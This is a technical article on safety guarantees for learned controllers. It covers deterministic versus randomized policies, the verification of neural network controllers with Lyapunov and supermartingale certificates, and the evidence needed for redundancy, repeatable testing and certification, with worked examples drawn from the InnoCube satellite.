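The mixed policy meets its limit while still taking the costly action on 30% of steps. That may be acceptable if the cost is a unit of fuel, but less so if the action is a dangerous manoeuvre. Individual runs can also exceed the limit. The total cost over ten steps averages 3, but it is higher in about 35% of runs.

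A controller with a counter can avoid both randomness and overspending by taking the costly action on three fixed steps out of every ten. This earns the same average reward and spends exactly 3. Randomness therefore helps in this example because the controller has no memory, as it did for the two states that looked identical.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. Part of the appeal of random policies is that they are easier to compute. Standard methods can find the best random policy for an average limit efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. McMahan's algorithm efficiently finds deterministic policies that are close to the best, for three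 kinds of limit:

- The average total cost over many runs stays within the budget.
- The total cost of every possible run stays within the budget.
- The running total stays within the budget at every moment of every possible run.

The second and third differ when costs can be negative. A car that runs out of fuel halfway and refuels later might meet a limit on its net fuel use for the trip, but it would break a limit that applies at every moment.

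In some applications, a deterministic policy is worth a lower reward. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) gives medical decisions as an example and measures the loss on test problems with hidden states. In a problem about choosing rocks to sample, the deterministic policy came within 1% of the random policy's reward for at least 80% of the starting estimates. Some other policies lost substantially more, so designers need to check the loss for their own problem.

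### Why a strict safety limit removes the need for chance

Mixing helps under the average limit in the example because steps that add nothing toward the limit offset steps that exceed it. A limit that applies separately to every history does not allow this. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this difference to prove that a deterministic policy is enough. If a policy chooses at random between two continuations, each must satisfy the limit on its own, so the controller can always take the one with the higher expected reward. Doing this at every history removes all the random choices without reducing the expected reward.

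*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for switching between controllers. At each step, a run-time monitor chooses between an untrusted controller and a simpler, trusted fallback. The designers might reward every step on which the untrusted controller is in charge, but the probability of ever entering an unsafe state must be zero. If any switching rule meets this requirement, one of the best safe rules is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

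The proof replaces the safety requirement with a penalty. Let n be the number of states, r the largest reward for one step and γ the discount factor. The penalty for an unsafe state is

r / (γⁿ·(1−γ))

A run can earn a total reward of at most r/(1−γ). If a deterministic, memoryless rule ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than n steps, because otherwise it would revisit a state first and then repeat the same loop forever. Discounting over so few steps cannot make the penalty smaller than the total reward.

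With three states, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 13.7. Even if it arrives after two steps and is discounted to 11.1, it exceeds the 10 that the whole run can earn at most. An unsafe rule of this kind therefore has a negative total, while a safe rule cannot, because the original rewards are never negative. The problem now has a single total to maximise, so by the earlier result for fully observed states, it has a deterministic solution.

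The theorem assumes a finite number of states, discounted rewards and a monitor that observes the current state. Under these assumptions, a safety monitor gains nothing by choosing at random. Miller and colleagues' basic version also assumes that the plant responds predictably to each choice, but they extend the argument to random responses by increasing the penalty. The penalty can become very large, reaching about 376,000 when the same formula is applied to 100 states instead of three.

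### Robot policies that start from noise

Many recent robot policies also generate actions from random numbers, though for a different reason. Diffusion policies start with random noise and remove it step by step until a sequence of actions remains. Flow-matching policies learn a continuous path from noise to actions. Larger models such as π0 combine this kind of action generator with a network pretrained on images and language (*Beyond Noise Steering*, 2026). These policies learn mainly from demonstrations, whereas InnoCube's policy learned by trial and error.

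Demonstrations can include several good ways to do the same thing. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would output 0 and drive into the obstacle. A flow policy can represent both choices. It draws a random number z and follows

da/dt = b(a, t, o), starting from a = z at t = 0

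until t = 1, where o is the observation and b is a learned velocity. In this example, a perfectly trained policy carries positive starting values to +1 and negative ones to −1, so it steers each way half the time.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the action is a deterministic function of z and the observation. A designer can therefore make the policy deterministic by using the same z every time. The choice of z matters, because the example policy always steers right with z = 0.5, but with z = 0 the symmetry keeps its action at 0 and it hits the obstacle.

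Pan and colleagues tested whether real flow policies keep such distinct alternatives. They compared zero noise, fresh noise and an average of the actions from 64 random starting points. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into place, working through a series of kitchen tasks and hanging up a tool. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Zero noise | Fresh noise | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
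| Pushing a block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 78% | 80% | 76% |

If the policies had relied on choosing between very different actions, averaging should have caused many more failures. Even when the block could equally well go left or right, the samples all went to the same side. Across 28 benchmarks, networks that directly predict one action did about as well as flow policies with the same architecture, except on a few tasks that needed high precision.

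Flow policies still had an advantage on the precise tasks, even when the demonstrations came from a deterministic policy and contained no random alternatives. They hung a tool successfully 72% of the time, compared with 64% for direct prediction. Pan and colleagues attribute this to calculating an action in several steps, training each step, and adding some noise during training. A two-step policy that works this way performed about as well as the flow policies and used no random numbers once deployed. On these benchmarks, randomness helped mainly during training, though other tasks may have alternatives that a policy needs to preserve.

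Fixing the noise can even improve performance. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, left the weights of trained policies unchanged and searched for a good noise vector to start from at every step. They tried each candidate in several episodes, kept the one with the highest reward and tested it in new episodes. A fixed vector beat newly sampled noise on 46 of 51 tasks. In one simulated cube-picking task, it raised the success rate from 38.5% to 96%.

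Fixing the starting vector makes a policy deterministic only if that vector is its sole source of randomness. Some diffusion methods add new noise at every step, so a designer would have to fix that noise too or, as Patil and colleagues did, use a method that adds none. The search for a starting vector can only find behaviour that the frozen network can already produce.

The share of good vectors varies by task. When the task was moving a simulated can, only 2.5% of 200 random vectors did better than fresh sampling, while for one task with the larger π0 model more than half did. On a real robot picking up a block, the best vector in a small search raised the success rate from 80% to 98%. With another vector from the same search, the robot succeeded in only 2 of 50 trials, even though the policy was just as deterministic.

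## Stability and safety limits under a network and under random actions

A frozen network that always outputs its mean action is a fixed function, so engineers can prove the same kinds of properties about it as about a hand-written control law, although they need a computer to do the calculation. If the network samples its actions instead, the plant no longer settles exactly, and guarantees usually hold only with a certain probability.

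The table compares three controllers on whether they guarantee that the plant settles at its target and that it never leaves its safe set, the states it must stay within.

| Controller | Settles at the target | Never leaves the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written law | Short proof with a Lyapunov function | Follows from the same function |
| Network using its mean action | Computer proof for small systems, usually to within a small distance of the target | Computer proof for small systems |
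| Sampled policy | False, unless the randomness vanishes at the target | A limit on the probability of leaving, unless designers cut off the distribution |

### Bounding what a network can output

Running a network once gives its output for one observation, but a proof requires limits on the output that hold for every observation in a range. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. If a layer's inputs lie within a distance r of a central value c, its weighted sums lie within |W|·r of W·c + b, where W holds the weights, b holds the constants the layer adds, and |W| is W with its minus signs removed. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses this formula for controllers built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), which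 replaces negative numbers with zero.

These bounds are always valid but can be much too wide. Take a tiny network with two ReLUs:

output = max(0, θ+1) − max(0, θ), for θ between −1 and 1

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. An output of −1 would require θ to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both terms contain the same θ. If the output were a torque that must never be negative, the calculation would wrongly indicate that it could be.

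Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem and show that rearranging a formula can reduce it. In their example, a proof requires that a quantity is never positive. Interval arithmetic first places the quantity between −5.75 and 1.5, so the proof fails. After the formula is rearranged, the bounds tighten to −5 and 0, and the proof succeeds.

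A more general remedy is to bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, a widely used verification program, does this. In the example, θ+1 is never negative, so the first term is simply θ+1. The second term can be on either side of the bend. It lies below the line (θ+1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line α·θ for any slope α from 0 to 1. The output therefore lies between

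θ + 1 − (θ+1)/2 = (θ+1)/2 and θ + 1 − α·θ

The first expression is never less than 0. With α = 1, the second is 1, so the bounds match the true range. The upper bound would be 2 with α = 0, which is why the program searches for good slopes.

In larger networks the lines fit less well, so the program splits the range into pieces. Splitting improves even the bounds from plain interval arithmetic. On a piece of width w where θ is positive, interval arithmetic puts the tiny network's output between 1−w and 1+w, so pieces of width 0.25 lower the upper bound to 1.25. The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables to split. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. α,β-CROWN splits only the boxes whose bounds are still inconclusive, and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of them at once.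 The program completes the proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

α,β-CROWN took first place in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A wrong answer there costs 150 points and a right one earns 10, so a tool that guesses does badly.

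### From bounds on the torque to bounds on the motion

Limits on the torque are not enough to predict where the satellite will go. Reachability analysis, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists among the main techniques for checking networks, bounds where it can go. The analysis starts with a box of possible states, bounds the controller's output over that box, and calculates a new box that must contain every state reachable one step later. Repeating this gives a box for each step, and if none contains an unsafe state, the satellite is safe for that many steps.

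The dependency problem is worse here because each box includes the excess width of the one before. Suppose a network has learned exactly the hand-tuned law for the one-axis satellite. The satellite starts 9 to 11 degrees off target, turning at no more than 0.1 degrees per second in either direction. Eight seconds later, it must be between 3.1 and 4.1 degrees off target. A verifier that keeps only the highest and lowest torque at each step would give a range of −7 to 14 degrees. It doesn't account for the torque pushing against the error, so its boxes eventually grow by half every second, even though every real path settles. Linear bounds avoid much of this growth because they include how the torque depends on the angle and the turning rate.

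A chain of boxes also covers only a fixed number of steps. To prove that the satellite never leaves its safe set, engineers look for a smaller set inside it in which every state leads to another state in the smaller set. A satellite that starts there cannot leave, so checking a single step is enough to prove safety for all time.

### Learned Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov function V provides such a set. For the hand-tuned law, an engineer can derive V from the satellite's energy. There is no obvious formula for V when the control law is a network, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V.

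Ledesma Martin and Pauli's method is typical. Their controller first learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, because training both networks from random weights often fails. The second network then learns a rough V for that controller. After that, the two networks train together, while a search program looks for states at which V rises and adds them to the training data. Finally a verifier checks whether

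V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

holds throughout a region, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training. The verifier is necessary because V can fall at every training point and still rise somewhere between them. Some of the networks that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use for V are positive away from the target by construction, which leaves the verifier with one condition fewer to check.

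A satellite near the edge of the region and still turning outwards can leave it even while V is falling, and nothing has been checked outside. To prevent this, the designer can find the lowest value that V takes just outside the region and keep only the states inside with lower values. V decreases at the next step from any of these states, so the next state cannot lie outside. If the remaining set is within the safe set, one certificate guarantees both stability and safety.

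Near the target, V is almost zero and barely decreases, so the loose bounds and rounding errors can hide the decrease. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, and the proof no longer shows that the plant settles exactly. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) choose this neighbourhood so that they can still prove that the plant enters it in finite time and stays there. That is enough for a camera that has to point within 1 degree, provided the neighbourhood is small enough.

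*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the excluded neighbourhood to a millionth of a unit in each variable. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and the lowest value of V on each piece is at one of its corners, so the method only has to check the corners to show that V is positive. To show that V falls, it combines the fixed slope of each piece with the plant's exact equations and splits the piece further if necessary.

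They also prove that this kind of check is co-NP-complete. One bad state is enough to show that a certificate is false, but no known method can efficiently show in every case that no bad state exists. Faster programs can check larger problems, but they don't remove this limit.

The number of systems a tool can certify also depends on how strict the check is. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran five existing tools on a total of 51 systems. The tools certified 19 by their own rules, some of which allow a numerical tolerance or leave out the neighbourhood of the target. Only 11 of those certificates were valid when the conditions had to hold exactly. In Cao and colleagues' own program, a language model proposes the certificate as a formula, and a solver or the proof checker Lean confirms each condition. The program certified 40 of the 51 systems, and 81 of the 105 in the full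 benchmark. The control laws it proposes are also formulas, so the result is evidence that exact proofs are practical, but not that they extend to large networks.

### The largest systems verified so far

The number of state variables limits these proofs more than anything else. The table shows results from 2025 and 2026 for systems with at least four state variables.

| Plant | State variables | What the researchers established | Computing time | Source |
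|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Full proof for a network controller | 21 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that it stays within a set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Drone moving in all directions | 12 | A million simulated runs that all settled, but no proof | not given | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Drone moving in all directions, simpler model | 10 | Proof that neighbouring paths converge | 11 minutes, including training | Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026 |
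| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Full proof for a network controller | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026 |
| Spread of a disease between ten places | 10 | Full proof, with no network in control | 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026 |

In the 2025 experiments, α,β-CROWN took three or four seconds for each plant with two state variables, while an older solver took up to 11 hours for the same plants. With four variables, the time rose to most of a day. For the drone with twelve, a search program could still find states where V failed to fall, even after long training. The certificate was therefore wrong, but the controller may not have been, since every simulated run settled.

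For the ten-variable drone, Harapanahalli and colleagues proved contraction rather than settling. A region is contracting if any two paths that stay inside it get closer together at a minimum rate. The drone can then follow a planned route, because its actual path approaches the planned one. The proof covers a region 20 metres wide in each direction and uses a controller with two layers of 32 units. They did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and the controller has no limit on the commands it can give. In simulation, some paths left the region and came back.

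Yarbrough and colleagues' ten-variable proof is for an epidemic model without a controller. Their largest plant controlled by a network was the robot arm, whose certificate has 3,010 flat pieces. The proof for the arm covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target position.

A small network that steers the one-axis satellite should be easy to verify, because the satellite has only two state variables. Verifying the network for the full InnoCube satellite would be harder. The satellite's attitude, turning rates and wheel speeds make nine variables, and the network also receives readings from the previous second, which a proof would have to treat as further variables.

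A proof for a network can cover more states than a proof for a conventional controller. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares a learned method with a linear quadratic regulator on a ring of linked systems, and the learned method gave a larger set of states that the plant cannot leave. The paper still describes verification in many dimensions as an open challenge. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a network that holds an iron ball at a fixed height with a magnet. The Lyapunov function V falls over a larger set of states than the proof covers, so the controller should also work from some starting points that have no guarantee.

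### An error that never dies out

The effect of random actions is easiest to see with one variable. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the satellite's pointing error every second:

x′ = 0.9·x

where x is the error in degrees and x′ is the error a second later. An error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.1 degrees in 22 seconds and keeps shrinking. The function V = x² falls by 19% at every step, so it proves that the error never exceeds its starting value and that the satellite settles. It makes no difference whether a hand-written law or a network at its mean action produces this behaviour.

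Now suppose that the policy samples its actions, and that the sampling adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees every second:

x′ = 0.9·x + noise

Each step removes part of the old error and adds some new error. The two balance when the standard deviation s of the total satisfies

s² = 0.81·s² + 0.01

which gives s of about 0.23 degrees. The satellite stays near its target without ever settling there.

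A limit of 1 degree is then 4.4 standard deviations away. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error exceeds that limit in about 13 seconds in every million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the satellite exceeds the limit about once a day. The chance of a violation during a five-minute observation is less than 0.4%, but over a year a violation is practically certain. No fixed safe set can contain this satellite forever, because a long enough run of random disturbances in the same direction will push it past any limit.

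The probability depends very strongly on the size of the noise. If the standard deviation of each draw were 0.05 degrees instead of 0.1, the satellite would exceed its limit about once in 11 billion years, and a reaction wheel would be far more likely to fail first. A probabilistic guarantee can therefore be as good as an absolute one in practice, if the designers know how large the noise is and the probability is small enough.

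The plant can also settle under random actions if the randomness fades out near the target. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is always a tenth of the current error. The average of x² then shrinks by 18% per step, and the error converges to zero with probability 1. If the policy's spread is the same everywhere, the error does not converge to zero, however good the mean action is.

### Certificates for a probability

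Calculating the probability directly works for one variable and a simple formula. For a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, researchers use a relative of the Lyapunov function called a supermartingale certificate. This is a function V of the state that is never negative and whose average over all possible next states is never higher than its current value. If V starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001.

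The reason is the same as for a gambler who starts with one coin, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1,000 coins, which happens with probability p. The average holding is then at least 1,000·p. The games cannot raise this average above the initial one coin, so p is at most 1/1,000. V can still rise in a single step, just as the gambler can win a round.

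The drifting satellite can have no such certificate for a 1-degree limit, because it is certain to exceed the limit eventually. A weaker version covers a fixed time. If V grows by at most c per step on average, then over N steps

probability of reaching an unsafe state ≤ (V at the start + c·N) / (lowest V in any unsafe state)

For the drifting satellite, V = e^(8x²) works. It is 1 on the target and 2,981 at the 1-degree limit, and its average growth is never more than 0.154 per step. For a five-minute observation that begins on target, the formula bounds the risk at (1 + 0.154·300)/2,981, or about 1.6%. The true risk is below 0.4%, so this certificate overstates it at least fourfold. Another V might give a tighter bound, and learning V automates the search for one.

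Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train networks as certificates of this kind. The certificates guarantee that, with at least a chosen probability, the plant reaches a goal and avoids all unsafe states, with no time limit. The method can check an existing policy, adjust one that fails the check or train a new one from scratch. They tested it on three reinforcement learning tasks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to plants that move continuously, such as a pendulum that a network balances against random disturbances, and verifies the certificates with interval arithmetic.

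The randomness in this research comes from the plant, such as from wind gusts. The method also applies to a sampled policy, because the average can include the random torques as well as the gusts. A hand-written law also has only probabilistic guarantees when the plant has random disturbances, unless those disturbances have a known maximum. If gusts already make the guarantee probabilistic, sampling the actions raises the risk but doesn't change the kind of guarantee.

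A certificate cannot make a poor policy safe. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that existing controllers, especially deep policies, often do not have a high probability of reaching their goals safely. Engineers then retrain the policy and try to certify it again, with little guidance on what to change. The paper proposes training the controller and its certificate together instead.

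### Removing or limiting the randomness

Designers who want an absolute guarantee can use the policy's mean action instead of a random one, which returns the drifting loop to x′ = 0.9·x. This does not weaken the proof as long as the policy does not need random actions for its task.

If sampling is useful, as it was for the patrol drone with an intruder, designers can cut off the distribution instead. The program discards any draw too far from the mean and draws again. Suppose that after this the noise in the drifting loop never exceeds 0.1 degrees either way. If the error is at most 1 degree now, then one second later it is at most

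0.9·1 + 0.1 = 1 degree

The satellite never exceeds its limit. This guarantee is as absolute as one for a deterministic controller, because the proof holds for every remaining draw, regardless of its probability. For a network, the verifier can treat the deviation from the mean as an extra input that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, which adds one more variable to split.

Cutting off the noise at 0.1 degrees discards about a third of all draws. The typical error falls to about 0.12 degrees, but the proof leaves no margin below the 1-degree limit, because in principle the most extreme draw could occur every second. With a cut-off at 0.2 degrees, the worst-case error would be 2 degrees and the proof would fail, even though errors above 1 degree would be very rare. The proof would hold at that cut-off with a stronger controller that removes a fifth of the error each second. The satellite would still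 never settle exactly on the target, because the noise continues there.

Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, apply a similar idea to a learned command as a whole. A policy trained with PPO provides the main commands for a simulated F-18 recovering from a spin, and a conventional controller corrects them. Their stability proof treats the policy as an input of limited size, without analysing the network's weights. The conventional controller must be strong enough to overcome the largest mismatch between the learned command and the one the aircraft needs. In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting conditions, the aircraft consistently reached its target attitude.

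This approach avoids having to verify large networks, so it suits policies far too big for the methods in the table. But each restriction also removes some of the freedom that made the policy worth training. A policy that may deviate from a trusted command by only 5% can do little harm, but it is also of little use when a fault calls for a completely different command.

### The model behind every proof

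The strongest objection to all these guarantees, for modes and networks alike, is that a proof is about equations, which the real plant may not obey. If a technician has wired the reaction wheel in reverse, the Lyapunov proof for the hand-tuned law is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that satellite. The same is true of a certificate that a verifier has checked over millions of boxes. Even proofs in Lean give guarantees under explicitly stated assumptions, as Cao and colleagues put it.

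Delay is a less obvious gap between the model and the machine than a reversed wheel. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* that sensors, communication links and processors occasionally cause long delays. A learned policy is usually sensitive to the time between observation and action, and a rare delay can produce observations unlike any in its training. Delays can also destabilize hand-written control laws. InnoCube's hand-tuned gains keep the one-axis satellite stable when readings are two seconds old, but its swings grow when the delay reaches three seconds. A proof that assumes instant readings would not reveal the problem in either case.

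The model should also include the computer that runs the controller, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real processors round their results. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to standardize the software version and processor type because some counterexamples lay so close to a limit that rounding could determine whether they counted. Leaving a margin between the proved bound and the limit deals with this problem with little effort.

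The gap between the verified model and the real plant can be larger if the model is learned. The verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts a network as the plant model, which helps when the equations are unknown. The proof then covers only the learned model, so engineers must separately establish how far the real plant can depart from it.

Designers can build some uncertainty into a proof. For example, they might give the verifier the satellite's inertia as an extra input that ranges 15% either side of nominal, so that the result holds for every value in that range. The hand-written law's short proof already covers a much wider range of inertia. A network's certificate holds only for the states and plants included in the check, and each extra variable makes the check slower.

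Proofs can still cover some situations that nobody anticipated, because an assumption may limit the size of an effect without specifying its cause. If a bound on the pointing error holds for all steady outside torques up to a certain size, it applies whether the torque comes from sunlight or from unexpected magnetism like InnoCube's. Sayyed and Sinha's proof likewise assumes a maximum mismatch, whatever its source. But no fixed bound of this kind describes a reversed wheel, because the unwanted torque grows with the controller's command.

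## Repeatable tests, redundant computers and certification

A proof holds only for the model it is based on, so engineers also need evidence from the machine and from how its software was developed. They repeat tests, compare the outputs of duplicate computers, check timing, estimate failure rates and trace each part of the program to a requirement. Random actions make it harder to repeat tests and compare outputs, but simple measures solve both problems. Aviation authorities rely heavily on tracing, but it fails for any large neural network, even a deterministic one.

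| Evidence | Network using its mean action | Sampled policy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated test gives the same result | Yes | No | Log the inputs and the random draws |
| Duplicate computers give the same output | Yes, if they receive the same inputs | No | Use the same draws in both, or the mean action |
| The action is ready on time | Yes | Yes, if the program limits redraws | Allow a fixed number of draws |
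| Testing alone can show an extremely low failure rate | No | No | None, and hand-written software has the same problem |
| Engineers can trace the program to its requirements | No | No | Trace the training process, which is weaker evidence |

### Repeating a test and replaying a failure

When a test fails, engineers usually run it again to find the cause, then correct the program and run the test a third time. If the controller is deterministic and the simulator's conditions are fixed, the second run reproduces the failure exactly and the third shows whether the correction worked. A policy that samples its actions may pass the second run by chance. If it fails in one run out of fifty, engineers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

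Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the test repeatable, but each seed produces only one sequence of draws. A drone that passes with one seed and flies with another will use a sequence that nobody tested. Engineers therefore need a fixed seed to find out why a failure happened and many seeds to estimate how often it will happen.

Replaying an incident in service also requires a record of everything the controller received. InnoCube's network takes in 39 numbers a second. At four bytes each, a full record of a 15-minute experiment, the longest that Djebko and colleagues could run, would take up about 140 kB, slightly more than the network's file. If the policy sampled its three torques, logging the sampled values would add 12 bytes a second. This is safer than logging only the random seed, because if the computer restarts or skips a cycle, the replay can get out of step with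 the original random sequence, which would make every later torque wrong.

Deterministic systems need such records too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches from the helicopter and avionics industry's point of view. It lists three purposes for data recording in EASA's guidance: monitoring whether a system is safe in use, helping the manufacturer reassess its safety, and investigating accidents.

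A replay shows how the controller responded to the recorded observations, but it cannot show whether a corrected controller would have avoided the accident. If the corrected version commanded a different torque, the satellite would move differently and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. Engineers would then need a simulator that reproduces the incident, including any wheel that did not respond to commands, and this is as true for hand-written modes as for learned policies.

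Repeatability also lets engineers check that the network on the machine matches the one they trained. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and convert it for a small processor. The InnoCube team wrote its own code to run the network on the satellite. Feeding the same inputs to both versions and comparing the torques would reveal a conversion error. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour, and to identify which evidence they must renew if they later change the processor.

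### Two computers that must agree

Designers of critical systems often run the same program on two or more computers so that one can reveal a fault in another. For this to work, healthy copies must deliver identical outputs in the same order within a set time, a property that Poledna, Burns and colleagues (2000) define in *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems*. A bit-by-bit comparison can then detect a fault, and with three copies a majority vote can also show which one is faulty.

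Suppose two computers, or channels, run the same sampled policy but make their own random draws. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single draw. Even if the comparison tolerates a difference of three standard deviations of the action noise, the proportion of steps with a false alarm is

P(|Z| > 3/√2) ≈ 3.4%

where Z follows the standard bell curve. In InnoCube's one-second loop, that would mean a false alarm about every half minute. A drone that acts 50 times a second would have about 1.7 false alarms a second.

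Doubling the tolerance to six standard deviations would reduce the satellite's false alarms to about two a day. But with the PPO example's noise of 0.20 mN·m, the comparison would accept differences of up to 1.2 mN·m. If one channel's torque were wrong by 0.6 mN·m, nearly a third of the wheel's maximum, the alarm would go off on only 1.7% of steps, so detecting the fault would take about a minute on average.

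Using the mean action in both channels solves the problem. Sharing the random draws also works, as long as both channels use the same draw at the same step. If one channel misses a step, its draws will lag by one, and the two channels will disagree from then on as if their draws were independent. Designers can avoid this by calculating each draw from the step number instead of from the previous draw.

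Shared draws do not protect the plant from bad luck, however, because both channels then command the same unlucky torque.

With three channels, designers can also keep the draws independent and use the middle of the three commands. This discards an extreme output from any one channel and reduces the random spread by about a third. Averaging the commands would be riskier, because averaging a left turn and a right turn around an obstacle can produce a course straight into it.

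Getting redundant computers to agree was a problem long before anyone considered running learned policies on them. Poledna and colleagues describe two sensors that measure the same temperature but read 100 °C and 99.99 °C. Similarly, if two gyroscopes on the one-axis satellite differ by a hundredth of a degree per second, the hand-tuned law gives torques that differ by about 0.003 mN·m. A bit-by-bit comparison would report a fault even though both channels are healthy. The computers therefore have to exchange their readings and agree on one set before calculating their outputs.

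Scheduling can make redundant computers disagree even when their readings match. In one of Poledna and colleagues' examples, two processors run the same two tasks, but one processor is still busy with a third task when the first is due. By the time it finishes, the second task is also waiting and has higher priority, so this processor completes the second task before the first, while the other processor does the reverse. In an industrial plant, such a difference could lead one computer to shut the process down while the other keeps it running. Voting cannot determine which computer is right without detailed knowledge of the application.

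Redundant computers could agree on every scheduling decision before acting on it, but this was too slow for the car network that Poledna and colleagues considered. Each agreement took at least 400 microseconds, and the application had to schedule up to 10,000 tasks a second, or one every 100 microseconds. Their alternative gives every copy of a task the same version of each message, even if the copies run at slightly different times, and needs no extra communication.

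InnoCube avoids the problem because its second control board is a spare that normally stays off. This saves power and needs no voting, but it means no second computer checks the torques as the first one calculates them.

Two copies of one network misjudge a situation in the same way, so comparing their outputs detects hardware faults but not errors in what the network learned. Designers could instead use two networks from separate training runs. But *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that at the failure rates critical systems need, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

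The same concern applies to networks trained in the same simulator, since they share its errors. If two networks each fail on one flight in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in ten billion flights. If just 1% of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in ten million flights, a thousand times as often.

### Meeting the deadline

A controller that calculates the right torque too late can still lose control of the plant, so engineers have to know its longest running time. Plain networks suit this requirement because they perform the same multiplications for every input, so their running time hardly varies. InnoCube's network takes 38 milliseconds, less than 4% of the one-second loop. It uses about 140 clock cycles per multiplication, and Djebko and colleagues made no special effort to optimise the code, so it could probably run faster.

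If the loop ran 50 times a second, each action would have to be ready within 20 milliseconds, and the network would miss that deadline on the same processor. But engineers would discover this from a few measurements. Timing can be harder to guarantee for conventional methods that search for a good command, such as model predictive control, if they need more rounds of searching in difficult situations.

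Random draws normally take very little time, but there is no limit to how many times in a row a program may have to redraw. In the drifting-satellite example, the program discarded every draw more than one standard deviation from the mean, or about a third of them. If a 50 Hz controller has time for only ten draws, all ten will be rejected about once every half hour. The controller could then use the mean action, which is always within the cut-off, so the safety proof would still hold.

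### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli give a similar range for critical systems in general, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need a failure-free period of

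T = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to complete the test. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft would need 34 years, and any failure would lengthen the test.

Testing can take impractically long even when testers correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli made such an extrapolation using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

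A simulator that runs much faster than real time shortens testing. Butler and Finelli accepted this exception to their argument for slow systems that testers can check quickly, but thought it irrelevant to real-time control because checking each answer usually took at least as long as producing it. Modern simulators weaken this part of their argument. The final round of InnoCube's training covered a billion simulated seconds, or about 278,000 hours. A test of that length without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.1 in 100,000 hours. That limit is still 11,000 times the target rate, but running 11,000 such tests is conceivable with enough processors.

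However, tests in the simulator would establish only the simulated satellite's failure rate. Its wheels always start immediately, while the real ones sometimes take 20 seconds. If such a difference causes one failure in a million hours, no amount of testing in that simulator will reveal it.
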